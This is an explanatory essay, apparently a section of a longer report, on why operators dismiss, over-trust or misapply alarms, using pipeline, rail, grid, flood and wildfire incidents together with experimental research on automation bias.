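Repeated alarms are also less informative when one harmless explanation could account for all of them. If a lasting fault in the alarm system could have caused two alarms, the second adds little evidence of a real hazard. An operator who believes there is such a fault can therefore hear eight alarms and treat them as one recurring false alarm.

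Controllers can test an explanation for an alarm by checking what else should be true if it is right. If lost communications were causing the leak alarms, the two should have tended to occur together, and the controllers could have seen from the alarm log that they did not. The alarm after every restart was more ambiguous. A leak would produce that pattern, but readings at the two ends of a healthy pipeline also disagree for a few minutes after a pump starts. The controllers should have given more weight to the hand comparison, because it continued for two hours with the pump running and still showed oil missing. Late recognition of a leak also worsened the much larger spill at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010.

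### Too many alarms at once

A controller who believed every alarm could still miss an important one if there were too many to examine. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the crash to a faulty track circuit. A track circuit sends an electrical signal through a section of rail, and a train's wheels divert the signal, which shows that the section is occupied. The circuit near Fort Totten had missed almost every train for five days. On the day of the crash, it showed the track as empty where the first train had stopped, so the control system commanded the next train to go at 55 miles an hour.

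Software in the control centre raised an alarm when a track circuit's readings did not fit those of its neighbours. Each week, about 5,000 alarms were for circuits that seemed to show a train where there was none, and about 3,000 were for circuits that seemed to miss a train. Together they averaged one every 75 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms.

The transit authority classed these alarms as minor because faulty circuits set off so many of them. That put a circuit that could no longer detect trains in the same category as thousands of routine glitches. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The circuit's symbol on the controllers' map could also return to normal without anyone responding.

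Trusting the alarms more would not have solved this problem. If a proper check took five minutes, 8,000 checks a week would occupy four people around the clock. Each console normally had two controllers, who shared one alarm screen and also had trains to run.

The NTSB wrote that this many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. It inferred this from the number of alarms and had no measurements of how controllers' responses changed as alarms accumulated. The NTSB also found it unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, and noted that their displays were not designed to warn of collisions. It concluded that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the crash. The case is strong evidence that a large number of alarms can hide a dangerous fault, but weaker evidence about how it affects people's judgement.

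Some problems with the alarm displays have continued. An audit of the control centre by the Metro's safety regulator, WMSC (2025), found that alarms in the Advanced Information Management system, which controllers also used in 2009, were not standardised from desk to desk, and that someone had altered controllers' consoles without their knowledge.

### Alarms switched off during another task

An operator can also dismiss an alarm before it sounds, by switching it off. On 19 May 2015, a corroded pipeline burst near Refugio State Beach in California and released about 2,934 barrels of oil, about 500 of which reached the ocean. PHMSA's *Plains Pipeline, LP, Line 901 Crude Oil Release, May 19, 2015* (2016) describes what happened in the control room in Midland, Texas.

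That morning a pump further along the system stopped unexpectedly while a technician was working at its station. The controller stopped the pump that fed the pipeline, then restarted it about four minutes later. At about 10:55 the flow surged, and the pressure rose to 721 pounds per square inch before falling to 199. More flow with less pressure usually means a pipe has burst. The controller, who was busy trying to restart the other pump, did not recognise the signs.

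The controller expected the pump trouble to set off the leak-monitoring system, which compared the flow in with the flow out. Sometime between 11:15 and 11:22, he asked the acting shift supervisor to switch off its alarms, and the supervisor did. By then the pipe had been leaking for at least 20 minutes. The controller shut the line down at 11:30, after two failed attempts to restart the other pump, but he still did not know about the leak.

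News reports emphasized the disabled alarms. Claims Journal's *Prolonged California Oil Spill Due to Corroded Pipeline* (2016) correctly said near the top that operators had turned off an alarm that would have signalled a leak. But the company calculated, at PHMSA's request, that the alarm would have sounded only about two minutes before the shutdown. Leaving it on could at best have stopped the pump slightly sooner.

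A low-pressure alarm on the pipeline could have helped much earlier. It sounded within about three minutes of the rupture, but it was not marked high-priority, and it cleared within a minute when the pressure rose above 210 pounds. The broken pipe then kept leaking at a steady 210 to 211 pounds, and the alarm stayed silent because the company had set its threshold too low. PHMSA said the threshold should have been above 211.

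The two-minute figure may still understate the harm of switching off the leak alarms. The company did not find the burst until 13:27, nearly two hours after the shutdown, and its staff only then asked the controller to close a nearby valve. A leak alarm at 11:28 might have prompted an earlier search. But the controller had already decided that the pump trouble would be the cause of any such alarm, so he might well have dismissed it.

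People at the scene also had a reason to doubt that the pipeline was the source. At about 12:55, a company representative saw oil in the sea and told firefighters that he did not think it came from Line 901. He reasoned that because the pipeline ran on the inland side of the highway, a leak would have sent oil across the road. The oil was actually flowing under the road through a culvert that the company's spill plan had not accounted for.

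### Does the cry-wolf effect hold outside the laboratory?

Most field research on the cry-wolf effect concerns the public's response to weather warnings, and its findings conflict. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found more casualties where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms might differ in ways that the analysis missed.

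Surveys are closer to behaviour, although they rely on self-reports. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action. But residents' estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so it is hard to see how they could have learned distrust from it. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim et al., 2019) reports a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, in which a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter.

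The cry-wolf effect on the public is therefore unproven and may be small, but there is good reason to expect a stronger effect among operators. A resident hears a few tornado warnings a year and may never find out whether one was false, because the tornado could have touched down in the next town. A controller can hear several alarms in a shift and usually learns soon afterwards that nothing was wrong. Each false alarm also creates extra work for the controller and may lead to an awkward conversation with a supervisor.

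Unlike residents, operators have instruments, colleagues and written procedures. These should keep operators from ignoring alarms if the instruments point to the right place and the company has trained them to follow the procedure, but neither was true on Platform Elly.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested people on a decision much like an operator's. Over many trials, participants used overnight temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads unsalted brought a large penalty if they froze. Participants followed the advice less, and made worse decisions, when it had produced many more false alarms. But slightly lowering the number of false alarms did not significantly improve their decisions or their willingness to follow the advice. If operators behave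 the same way, a company that removes only a few false alarms may see no change in how they respond to the remaining warnings.

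## When do operators trust the system too much?

Operators are most likely to trust a system too much when it has worked well for a long time and other tasks compete for their attention. This is usually harmless because the system is usually right. It becomes dangerous when the system fails without any sign, or when the operator never looks at contradicting evidence or gives it too little weight.

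### Omission, commission and complacency

Researchers divide automation bias into *omission errors* (failing to act because no alert came) and *commission errors* (following a wrong alert despite contrary evidence). A dam engineer makes an omission error by leaving the gates shut because the high-water alarm has not sounded, even though the headwater reading on the same screen has been climbing for an hour. The engineer makes a commission error by opening the gates when the alarm sounds while a camera shows the reservoir at its usual level.

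*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It differs from automation bias, which affects how people weigh what they see. An engineer who stops checking the headwater reading is complacent, while one who sees it climbing but decides that the alarm would have sounded if anything were wrong shows automation bias. Both engineers leave the gates shut, so an investigator can't tell from the outcome alone which error occurred.

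People can become complacent even when they know a system's limits. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and admitted that this was "not a recommended use". Within weeks, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. That driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

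### What the experiments found

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, and half had only the flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the computer had far lower response rates.

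The comparison group's results show that the instruments gave enough information to do the task, so the other students' extra errors most likely came from having the computer. This is good evidence of bias, but the experiment can't show how often such errors happen in a control room, where aids may fail much less often and the staff are not students.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency arises in both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with two-person crews and people working alone, training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors (acting on a wrong alert) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). This may be because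 people have a moment to remember their training when an alert appears, but get no such reminder when the system stays silent.

The crews in that experiment were as likely as people working alone to make either error. A colleague may therefore be a weak safeguard if both people rely on the same screen. On Platform Elly, too, a second controller did not correct the first one's mistake.

A failure seems to do more harm when the system does more of the work. A meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, from systems that only filter information to systems that choose and carry out an action. It used rank correlations, which are +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse. More automation tended to help when the system worked (average correlation +0.51) and to hurt when it broke down completely and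 people had to do the task themselves (−0.34).

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only provide information with systems that also help choose the action, with correlations of +0.68 in normal use and −0.90 after a failure. People may understand a situation better when they still have to choose the action themselves. Most hazard warnings only provide information, so this result suggests they carry less of this risk than systems that select a response.

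That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers singled out the six experiments in a follow-up analysis. A rank correlation also shows how consistent an effect is but not how large. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students. The participants also had to take over after a breakdown, whereas an operator whose alarm fails without any signal may not know that they need to.

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance, so they would rather develop design principles from observation.

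Research on partly automated cars also gives reason not to assume that automation always makes people inattentive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of this research. Some earlier studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but the evidence as a whole was mixed. Some studies found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

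### A dead alarm in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. Some of the earliest failures were on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Its operators depended on alarm software to give them visible and audible signs of events on the power system (IT World Canada). The software failed early that afternoon. The Register (2004) calls this a "silent failure" that left the operators unaware of what was happening.

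With the alarm dead, the operators' screens looked the same as they would have if the grid were healthy. Three high-voltage lines then touched trees and went out of service. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* says that the operators were unaware of the loss because of the dead alarm, and that they "took no action" that might have contained it.

FirstEnergy's reliability operator was watching some of the right readings. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, he was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for equipment to be adjusted to support it. But the task force found that FirstEnergy did not use an effective contingency analysis, a calculation of whether the grid could survive the loss of another line. This might have given the operators a separate reason for concern.

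Investigators disagreed about whether the alarm failure caused the blackout. The Register reports that the task force's final report lists it as a direct cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American grid-reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. NERC's view is useful because software will sometimes fail, and companies can prepare for that. For example, the software can send a regular "heartbeat" signal to a separate device, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. But NERC's view could also lead people to blame the operators for trusting a quiet screen, which would mean expecting them to notice something the screen did not show.

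Suppose an alarm reports 99.9 percent of line outages when it is working, but is not working 1 percent of the time. Overall it misses about 1.1 percent of outages, so an operator with no other information can reasonably trust the alarm's silence.

Now suppose that a neighbouring utility phones to say that a line is out, a field crew confirms it, and the alarm has said nothing. Either a working alarm has missed an outage, which it does 1 time in 1,000, or the alarm is dead. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dead is now about 91 percent:

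0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91

The more reliable an alarm is when it works, the more strongly a single confirmed miss suggests that it has stopped working. After such a miss, the operator should stop treating the alarm's silence as a sign that the other lines are safe.

### A leak that set off no alarm

On the evening of 15 November 2023, underwater landslides broke the seal of a fitting on Houston-based Third Coast's 18-inch crude oil pipeline in the Gulf of Mexico. About 1.1 million gallons escaped. The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* found that SCADA data had indicated a leak for more than 11 hours, but the controller received no alert.

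According to Insurance Journal, the controller noticed pressure changes at about 18:45, 45 minutes into his shift. The readings showed less oil leaving the pipeline than entering it, and at around 00:30 the amount leaving fell to zero. His supervisor recommended against a shutdown as the pressure dropped. Even after the outflow stopped, the controller and his colleagues kept the line running because they believed the instruments were at fault. Day-shift workers noticed the trend the next morning, began to shut the line down at about 06:30 and finished by 09:00.

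The lack of an alert probably made it easier to wait. But it was very little evidence that the line was intact, because Third Coast added a leak alarm to its SCADA system only after the accident. When a system cannot raise a leak alarm, the absence of one is equally likely with or without a leak, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the line is leaking. A controller can be wrongly reassured without over-trusting any particular alarm, just by assuming that a serious problem would set off some alarm.

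But the main error at Third Coast looks more like dismissing evidence. The controller saw the readings and doubted them, and the NTSB says his uncertainty about the data contributed to the spill's size. He and his colleagues may have given the readings too little weight because no alarm backed them up, but neither account says they reasoned this way. An alarm might not have changed their minds either. The controllers on Platform Elly had eight leak alarms and explained them all away. The NTSB compares these two spills and the one at Marshall, where controllers misread both data and alarms.

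Third Coast's new alarm compares current flow with historical patterns, and the company has added leak detection to its procedures and training. PHMSA later proposed its largest fine ever, $9.6 million, partly because, it said, the company had not established proper emergency procedures. In The Independent's *Record $9.6 million fine for Third Coast after substantial oil spill*, a company spokesperson says some of the allegations are inaccurate.

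### A forecast trusted over a stream gauge

People can also rely too much on a forecast when a direct measurement contradicts it. On the night of 19 March 2026, the North Shore of Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi, flooded. The emergency coordinators deciding whether to evacuate were not operators, but they faced a similar choice between sources.

According to the news outlet Civil Beat's reconstruction of the night, an afternoon report from the National Weather Service predicted about a quarter of an inch of rain. That evening, Honolulu's mayor was told to expect 2 to 3 inches over eight to ten hours. He later said that 10 inches had fallen in two hours. A radar on the island of Molokaʻi that would have helped forecasters locate the rain had been out of service since 12 March.

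Meanwhile, a gauge on the Kaukonahua Stream near Otake Camp, a key indicator of flooding in the town of Waialua, was rising.

| Time | Stream gauge near Otake Camp | Public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20:25 | Up 2 feet in two hours | None yet |
| 20:52 | | First flash-flood advisory |
| 22:57 | | Flash-flood warning for northern Oʻahu |
| 23:00 | About 24 feet | |
| About 23:30 | Nearly 27 feet | |
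| 23:39 | | Weather service warns of a "life-threatening situation" |
| 23:40 | 28 feet, where flooding begins | |
| 23:50 | 29.3 feet | |
| Midnight | Over 30 feet | Still no evacuation order |

Between 23:00 and 23:30 the stream rose about a foot every ten minutes, six times as fast as in the early evening. A coordinator who assumed that rate would continue would have expected the stream to reach flood level at about 23:40, which is when it did. On 13 March, less than a week earlier, the city had evacuated Otake Camp when the stream reached 29 feet.

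Randal Collins, who directs the city's emergency management department, accepted full responsibility for the response. He said the forecasts were vague, partly because of the radar outage, and that darkness and heavy rain made it hard to see what was happening on the ground. The coordinators were watching the gauge, but Otake Camp often floods, so the rising water did not alarm them enough to order an evacuation. Around midnight they were concentrating on reservoirs, because a dam failure could have killed thousands. Officials also said they had not wanted people driving on flooded roads in the dark.

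These reasons explain the delay in the early evening better than in the last hour. At 20:25, one fast-rising stream in a flood-prone place was weak evidence of a disaster. But the weather service had said its forecast had "atypically high uncertainty", which was a good reason to give the gauge more weight. By 22:57 the service was warning of flash floods, so the earlier forecast can't justify waiting after that. The dams better explain the delay, because they were a real danger competing for the coordinators' attention.

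The coordinators trusted the weather service's forecasts too much, but this was only loosely automation bias, because human forecasters help produce those forecasts. The gauge was the automated source, and the coordinators gave it too little weight.

### Was it bias or a sound bet that lost?

An operator can make a reasonable decision to rely on a system that then misses a hazard. On the imaginary pipeline, the chance of a leak in any hour when the detector is silent was about 1 in 3.5 million. With $20 million at stake, the average loss from ignoring that chance is less than $6 an hour. If a thorough manual check cost $200, checking every silent hour would cost about $1.75 million a year and avoid at most $50,000 in losses.

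Other evidence can quickly change this balance. Suppose the controller sees a pressure pattern that is 1,000 times likelier with a leak than without one, and that is independent of whatever kept the detector silent. The chance of a leak rises to about 1 in 3,500, and ignoring that risk now costs about $5,700 on average. This clearly justifies the $200 check, but not yet a $50,000 shutdown. A controller who doesn't check is trusting the detector's silence too much, even if the pipe turns out to be sound.

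Judging complacency requires the same kind of comparison. It makes sense to look less often at a gauge that rarely shows a problem, and an operator who watched every reading constantly would have no time for other work. To show complacency, an investigator would need to establish how often the operator should have looked, given the hazard's base rate and the time it takes to look, and then find that the operator looked less often than that.

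In a laboratory, researchers can detect bias by giving other people the same evidence without the aid, as Skitka and colleagues did. Accidents have no such comparison group, but sometimes there is a partial substitute. At Third Coast, a new shift looked at the same pipeline and began to shut it down. This suggests that the night crew had become attached to its explanation, but the new shift also had about six hours of zero outflow, stronger evidence than the night crew had at 00:30. On Oʻahu, the city had treated a 29-foot reading as grounds for evacuation six days earlier. That is good evidence that the coordinators gave the gauge less weight on the 19th, though the dams and the darkness might have justified some of the difference.

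People also show bias when they accept an explanation that is much less likely than a fault in the system. Kahn and colleagues give an example from outside infrastructure, the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. To believe the software, people had to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Trusting it was a clear commission error because the wrong output contradicted substantial other evidence, and each new accusation should have made a software fault seem more likely.

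An operator who misses something the system also missed may not have trusted the system too much. Alberdi (2009) argues that terms like "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of these errors and lead to ineffective remedies, since training and new procedures do not address every cause. For instance, a controller might miss a falling flow reading because it is on a screen he has no routine reason to open. An investigator who calls this over-reliance might recommend telling controllers to trust the alarms less, but moving the reading to the main screen would help more.

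## How do correct readings lead to wrong decisions?

A correct reading leads to a wrong decision when it provides different information from what the operator needs. This is misapplication. The threshold may be meant for a different hazard, or the rule may cover how high a value is but not how fast it is rising. Sensors may be too far apart or in the wrong place, and a rule may leave out the asset that is in danger.

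### A deadly flood below the warning level

On the morning of 26 August 2026, an avalanche of ice and rock sent a wall of mud and debris down a gorge from Nepal's border with China. The debris swept away hundreds of people and 22 concrete bridges, and damaged or destroyed a dozen hydropower plants. Devesh Belbase, a water-policy expert, set out the river-gauge readings in an opinion article for the Nepali Times. Nepal's gauges have two warning levels, amber and red, with red the more serious.

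| Gauge | Distance from the border gauge | Reading | Height alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasuwagadi | At the border | 1.62 m at 08:40, and falling | None before the flood destroyed the gauge |
| Syaphrubesi | 15 km | 3.8 m (last reading) | None before the flood destroyed the gauge |
| Betrawati | Further downstream | 3.55 m (last reading) | None before the flood destroyed the gauge |
| Malekhu | About 100 km | Up almost 4 m in ten minutes | Red at 11:20 |
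| Devghat | About 170 km | Peak of 6.57 m at 16:00 | None (amber is 7.3 m) |

Nothing suggests that the gauges were inaccurate. Their warning levels are based on past monsoon floods, in which rain drains off a whole catchment and raises the river to seasonal heights. A debris flow starts as a tall wall and loses height as it travels. By the time this one reached Devghat, its peak flow was one the river reaches every two or three years.

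The morning's flood bulletin was also a poor guide, although it looked right afterwards. At 08:00 it put Rasuwa, the border district, at high risk of flash floods. But it forecast the effects of rain, and it put 30 districts at some level of risk, which was normal for the monsoon, so a hydropower operator who shut down because of it would have been right by luck.

Belbase proposes a second alarm that sounds when a river rises abnormally fast, using the readings that gauges already send every ten minutes. He argues that it could have sounded at Malekhu before 11:30 and at Devghat by mid-afternoon. It would not have given an earlier warning at Malekhu, because the report that showed the 4-metre jump also showed the river above the red level. But it would have caught a flood that the height alarm missed at Devghat, where the river rose almost 2 metres in two hours on a day when it had been falling.

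A rate alarm would have helped much less in the gorge. At Rasuwagadi the last reading was low and falling, so the alarm would have stayed silent. At Syaphrubesi it could have worked only if the gauge had sent a reading that showed the jump before the flood destroyed it. To help, it would also have had to sound before 09:00, when a district office phoned the forecasters, who by 09:15 were sending text messages to 679,295 phones. The flood reached the border after 08:40, so it had to cover 15 km in under 20 minutes to reach Syaphrubesi before the call, and even then the alarm would have gained only minutes.

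The forecasters could also have treated the loss of the gauges as a warning. Losing one gauge means little during the monsoon, when equipment often fails. If several gauges stopped reporting one after another down the same river, it would be hard to explain as coincidence, though a shared power supply or data link could cause it.

### A hot wheel bearing between two detectors

A fixed threshold also hid a dangerous trend on the railway at East Palestine, Ohio. On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars derailed, some carrying hazardous chemicals, and a fire broke out.

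Trackside detectors measure each bearing's temperature with infrared sensors as a train passes. The NTSB found that the failing bearing passed three of these detectors.

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air | What the railway's rules required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | | 38°F | Nothing |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F | No stop |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F | Stop and remove the car |

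The railway's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was 170 degrees hotter than the air, or 115 degrees hotter than the other bearing on its axle. If the bearing was more than 200 degrees hotter than the air, they had to take the car out of the train. The detector at East Palestine raised a critical alarm, but the bearing failed while the crew was braking.

The reading at Salem showed only that the bearing was not yet hot enough to require a stop. The railway needed to know whether the bearing would last the 19 miles to the next detector. It had warmed by 65 degrees over the previous 11 miles, and at that rate it would have been about 215 degrees above the air temperature when it got there. A rule based on the projected temperature would have stopped the train at Salem.

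A detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine might also have detected the fault. If the bearing's temperature rose steadily between the two, it was about 178 degrees above the air temperature at the midpoint, just over the threshold for stopping the train. But a failing bearing can heat up faster and faster, in which case the midpoint reading would have been lower and the train might have continued.

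These calculations don't show how many trains with sound bearings a projection rule would stop. Brake heat, weather and small differences between detectors can make a sound bearing seem to be warming. To set such a rule, a railway would have to test it on records of trains that arrived safely.

The detectors also measured only the outer surface of the bearing, and the inside of a failing bearing can be much hotter. Security-camera footage from Salem appeared to show flames under the car, though the detector there recorded only 103 degrees.

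The Salem reading reached the railway's monitoring desk in Atlanta as a low-priority alert. One analyst was on duty, and nobody warned the crew. A second analyst might have noticed the trend, but the rules did not require a stop at 103 degrees. Extra staff would therefore have helped only if they had the authority to act on a trend.

### How a utility decides to cut the power

Wind can knock power lines together or blow branches into them, and the sparks can start a fire. California's utilities therefore sometimes cut power before dangerous weather arrives, which they call a public safety power shutoff. Southern California Edison (2026) described one such shutoff, on 15 July 2026, in a report to state regulators.

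Two days earlier, Edison's meteorologists had forecast strong "sundowner" winds in Santa Barbara and Los Angeles counties. The company activated an emergency team and began to warn customers. It then applied two tests to each circuit.

The first is the Fire Potential Index, a score from 1 to 17 for how likely a spark is to become a major wildfire. The index combines wind speed with the dryness of the air and vegetation. A circuit's score normally has to reach 13, or 12 near the coast.

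The other test is wind speed. For distribution lines, which carry power to homes and businesses, the threshold for bare wire usually starts at sustained winds of 31 miles an hour or gusts of 46, when debris can become airborne. For insulated wire, it starts at sustained winds of 40 or gusts of 58. Edison lowers these thresholds if, for example, a circuit has known defects or firefighters are in short supply.

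On the day, the team switched from forecasts to weather-station readings, which update every ten minutes. It starts to cut power when the wind reaches a circuit's trigger, or when it is close to the trigger and rising. These were the figures for the Concepcion circuit, which has 251 customers:

| | Forecast | Trigger | Measured at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind (mph) | 35.1 | 26.5 | 14.3 |
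| Gusts (mph) | 53.6 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| Fire Potential Index | 12 | 12 | 12.2 |

Edison cut the power at 16:39. The gusts exceeded their trigger by only 0.2 miles an hour and the sustained wind was far below its trigger, so the gusts alone appear to have been enough to prompt the shutoff. Crews inspected the lines before the company restored power the next afternoon.

In two shutoffs, most of the customers Southern California Edison warned kept their power. In the first, it warned 5,587 customers across all circuits and cut off 453. In the second, on 26 July, it warned 5,631 and cut off 65 (Southern California Edison, 2026).

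Edison also compares the risk of a wildfire with the risk of an outage. For the Concepcion circuit, it simulated a fire that burned about 5,400 acres and threatened 76 buildings. It compared that fire with a 24-hour outage, counting $250 in financial losses per customer and an estimate of deaths and injuries based partly on the 2003 blackout. The wildfire score was 125 times the outage score. Edison treats any ratio above 1 as support for a shutoff.

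That ratio may be a misapplication too. Edison describes the calculation as covering the damage a fire would do, but does not mention the chance that the circuit would start one. If the calculation leaves out that chance, the cost-loss rule favours a shutoff only when the chance of a fire is above 1 in 125. The ratio also had little effect on which circuits lost power. It was above 20 for all ten circuits that had a ratio, and the circuit with the highest ratio, 1,019, stayed on.

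It is hard to tell afterwards whether a shutoff was necessary. Crews found no wind damage after the 15 July shutoff. Edison argues that this doesn't prove the shutoff was unnecessary, because a branch could have hit a wire while the power was off and then blown away. The argument is sound, but it means the company can't easily count its false alarms.

### Wind readings before the Eaton fire

On 7 January 2025, a fire started under a transmission tower in Eaton Canyon, above the Los Angeles suburb of Altadena. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Forecasters had predicted gusts of 60 to 80 miles an hour, and up to 90 in the mountains. Southern California Edison had cut power to some distribution lines but not to the canyon's transmission lines, which carry power in bulk on steel towers.

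Steven Powell, the utility's chief executive, defended that decision in the Los Angeles Times' *Altadena winds weren't strong enough to warrant Edison shutting off transmission lines*. He said winds usually had to reach 60 to 80 miles an hour before the company considered cutting off transmission lines, and that its readings were lower. The table combines figures from that article and the Los Angeles Times' *Key takeaways from investigation into Edison's role in the deadly Eaton fire* (2026).

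| Time | Gusts at Edison's station by Eaton Canyon Park | Gusts at a station half a mile from the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | 63 mph | |
| About 18:00 | 59 mph | |
| Just before the fire, at 18:11 | | Up to 68 mph |
| By 19:00 | | Up to 85 mph |
| 21:30 | 70 mph | |

Two of the readings before the fire were within Powell's range, so whether the wind passed the threshold depends on the exact figure for each line. A company spokeswoman said none of the lines in the canyon met the criteria. Edison's rules of June 2026 similarly let the company adjust the threshold for transmission lines. It starts at gusts of 82 miles an hour, but the company can lower it to 62 because of a line's condition or the fire risk. The gusts before the fire were between those two figures.

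Van Derbeken's *Edison warned about wind monitoring before Eaton Fire* reports that state safety officials told Edison in 2022 that taking a wind reading every ten minutes was "well below" the practice of utilities to its north and south, which took one every 30 seconds. Scott Stephens, a fire scientist, said that a gust could come and go between readings. Edison replied that its system captured three-second gusts and followed World Meteorological Organization guidance.

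How much the ten-minute interval matters depends on what each station reports. If a station sends the strongest gust since its last report, the interval delays the information but loses no peaks, whereas if it sends only the gust at that moment, it can miss most of them. More frequent readings would still not have shown the wind at the tower, which stood in the hills away from both stations.

OPB's *5 takeaways from NPR's investigation into the role of distribution lines* (2025) reports that Edison left most of Altadena's distribution circuits on that day. Firefighters went out at least 35 times because of fallen or arcing wires, 30 of them before 18:00. These callouts are stronger evidence for shutting off the distribution circuits than for shutting off the transmission lines, which can withstand much more wind.

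### The line that carried no power

The Eaton Fire started at a tower on a line that had carried no power since 1971. In August 2026, after an 18-month investigation, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026) attributed the fire to electrical arcing (electricity jumping across a gap) on this tower. Toohey's *What sparked the deadly Eaton Fire?* describes video of two arcs in quick succession, after which burning material fell into dry brush. The brush caught fire within 12 seconds.

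The idle line most likely drew its power from the 12 live lines beside it, through induction. Alternating current in one wire creates a changing magnetic field, which can drive a current through a parallel wire that isn't connected to anything.

Edison's parent company acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Edison says dormant powerline is a leading theory for cause of Eaton* (2025) that current rose briefly on four Edison lines over the canyon at about the time the fire began. The South Pasadenan's *Eaton Fire Investigation Concludes* links this surge to a fault on another line about five circuit miles away. A larger current creates a stronger magnetic field, so the surge would have induced more current in the idle line.

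Edison had installed grounding equipment at both ends of the idle line to carry any stray current into the earth. But lawyers for fire victims say in a court filing that a connector at the tower had only one of its four bolts, which left an air pocket. The investigators also found broken equipment at one of the line's towers, and an Edison lineman told them it was already broken the year before.

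The evidence for induction is good but not conclusive. The surge came at the right moment, the line had no other known source of power, and poor grounding would explain the arcs. But the fire department's announcement doesn't explain how the line became energised, and the published reports are redacted. Before the findings came out, an engineer told Van Derbeken that wind might have pushed a live line too close to the idle one. *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked* (Stone, 2026) reports that Pedro Pizarro, who heads the parent company, doubts anyone will establish the exact mechanism.

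Edison's data had suggested that nothing was wrong. *Edison Shares New Details on Transmission Lines in Eaton Amid Wildfire Probe* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the company told regulators the extra current stayed within the lines' design limits and did not trigger their protection systems. That may well be accurate, but those limits protect the lines that carry the current and don't show whether the surge is safe for a badly grounded line next to them.

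The shutoff rule has the same gap. Edison's June 2026 rules set wind thresholds for transmission lines according to what their structures can withstand. These thresholds help predict whether a live line will break in the wind, but not whether it will energise an idle one. The rules do not mention idle lines. Because an idle line is already off, the operator could have protected it during the storm only by cutting power to the live lines beside it, even if their own towers were in no danger. Edison's explanations of its decision in January 2025 also concern the wind on the live lines, and I found no sign in them that it considered the idle line.

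Edison knew that induction could energise a disconnected line. The victims' lawyers describe a company training video about a 2007 incident in which a line that crews had switched off for work became energised while lying on the ground and started several fires. Nearby lines energised the same circuit again in 2018, electrocuting a lineman. Edison's spokeswoman said the incident in the video was different and that the company had never seen an idle transmission line start a fire. The distinction is fair, but the earlier cases were reason enough to inspect the grounding of idle lines.

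### What a lower threshold would have cost

If induction caused the fire, shutting off the neighbouring lines before 18:11 would probably have prevented it. A lower wind threshold might therefore have worked, even though Edison would have been guarding against a different danger. But transmission shutoffs can affect far more people than neighbourhood ones.

The state's grid operator had studied such shutoffs in 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison knew before Eaton fire that cutting power risked igniting blaze*, cutting a few important lines, including some through Eaton Canyon, could have had a "direct load impact" of 900 to 1,000 megawatts. An energy researcher said this meant customers would lose power and other lines would become overloaded. Overloaded lines can heat up, sag and arc, so a shutoff meant to prevent a fire could cause one. A $17.3 million upgrade might have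 reduced the danger, but Edison had not finished it.

Critics could also misapply this study. The grid operator said it designed the study to examine which upgrades to build, not to guide shutoffs. Edison said the study played no part in its decision on 7 January. The figures show that a transmission shutoff could be dangerous, but not how dangerous one would have been that evening, which would depend on demand and which lines were available.

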